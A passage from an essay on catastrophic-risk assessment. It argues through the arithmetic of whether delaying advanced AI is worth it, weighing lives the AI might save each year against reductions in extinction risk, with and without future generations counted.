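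They set that limit because counting all future lives equally could justify almost any sacrifice for a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction. When it includes future lives, *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* puts the acceptable risk of destroying the planet far below one in 10²² a year, which is too low for any regulator to confirm.

Delaying advanced AI is a harder case, because a delay could also lead to deaths. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a one-year delay would mean 6 million more deaths. Counting only people alive today, the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by more than about 0.07 percentage points. If AI could prevent nearly all deaths, as Turchin hopes, the delay would have to lower that chance by more than about 0.7 points. Counting 73.8 billion future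 lives as well would make both thresholds ten times lower.
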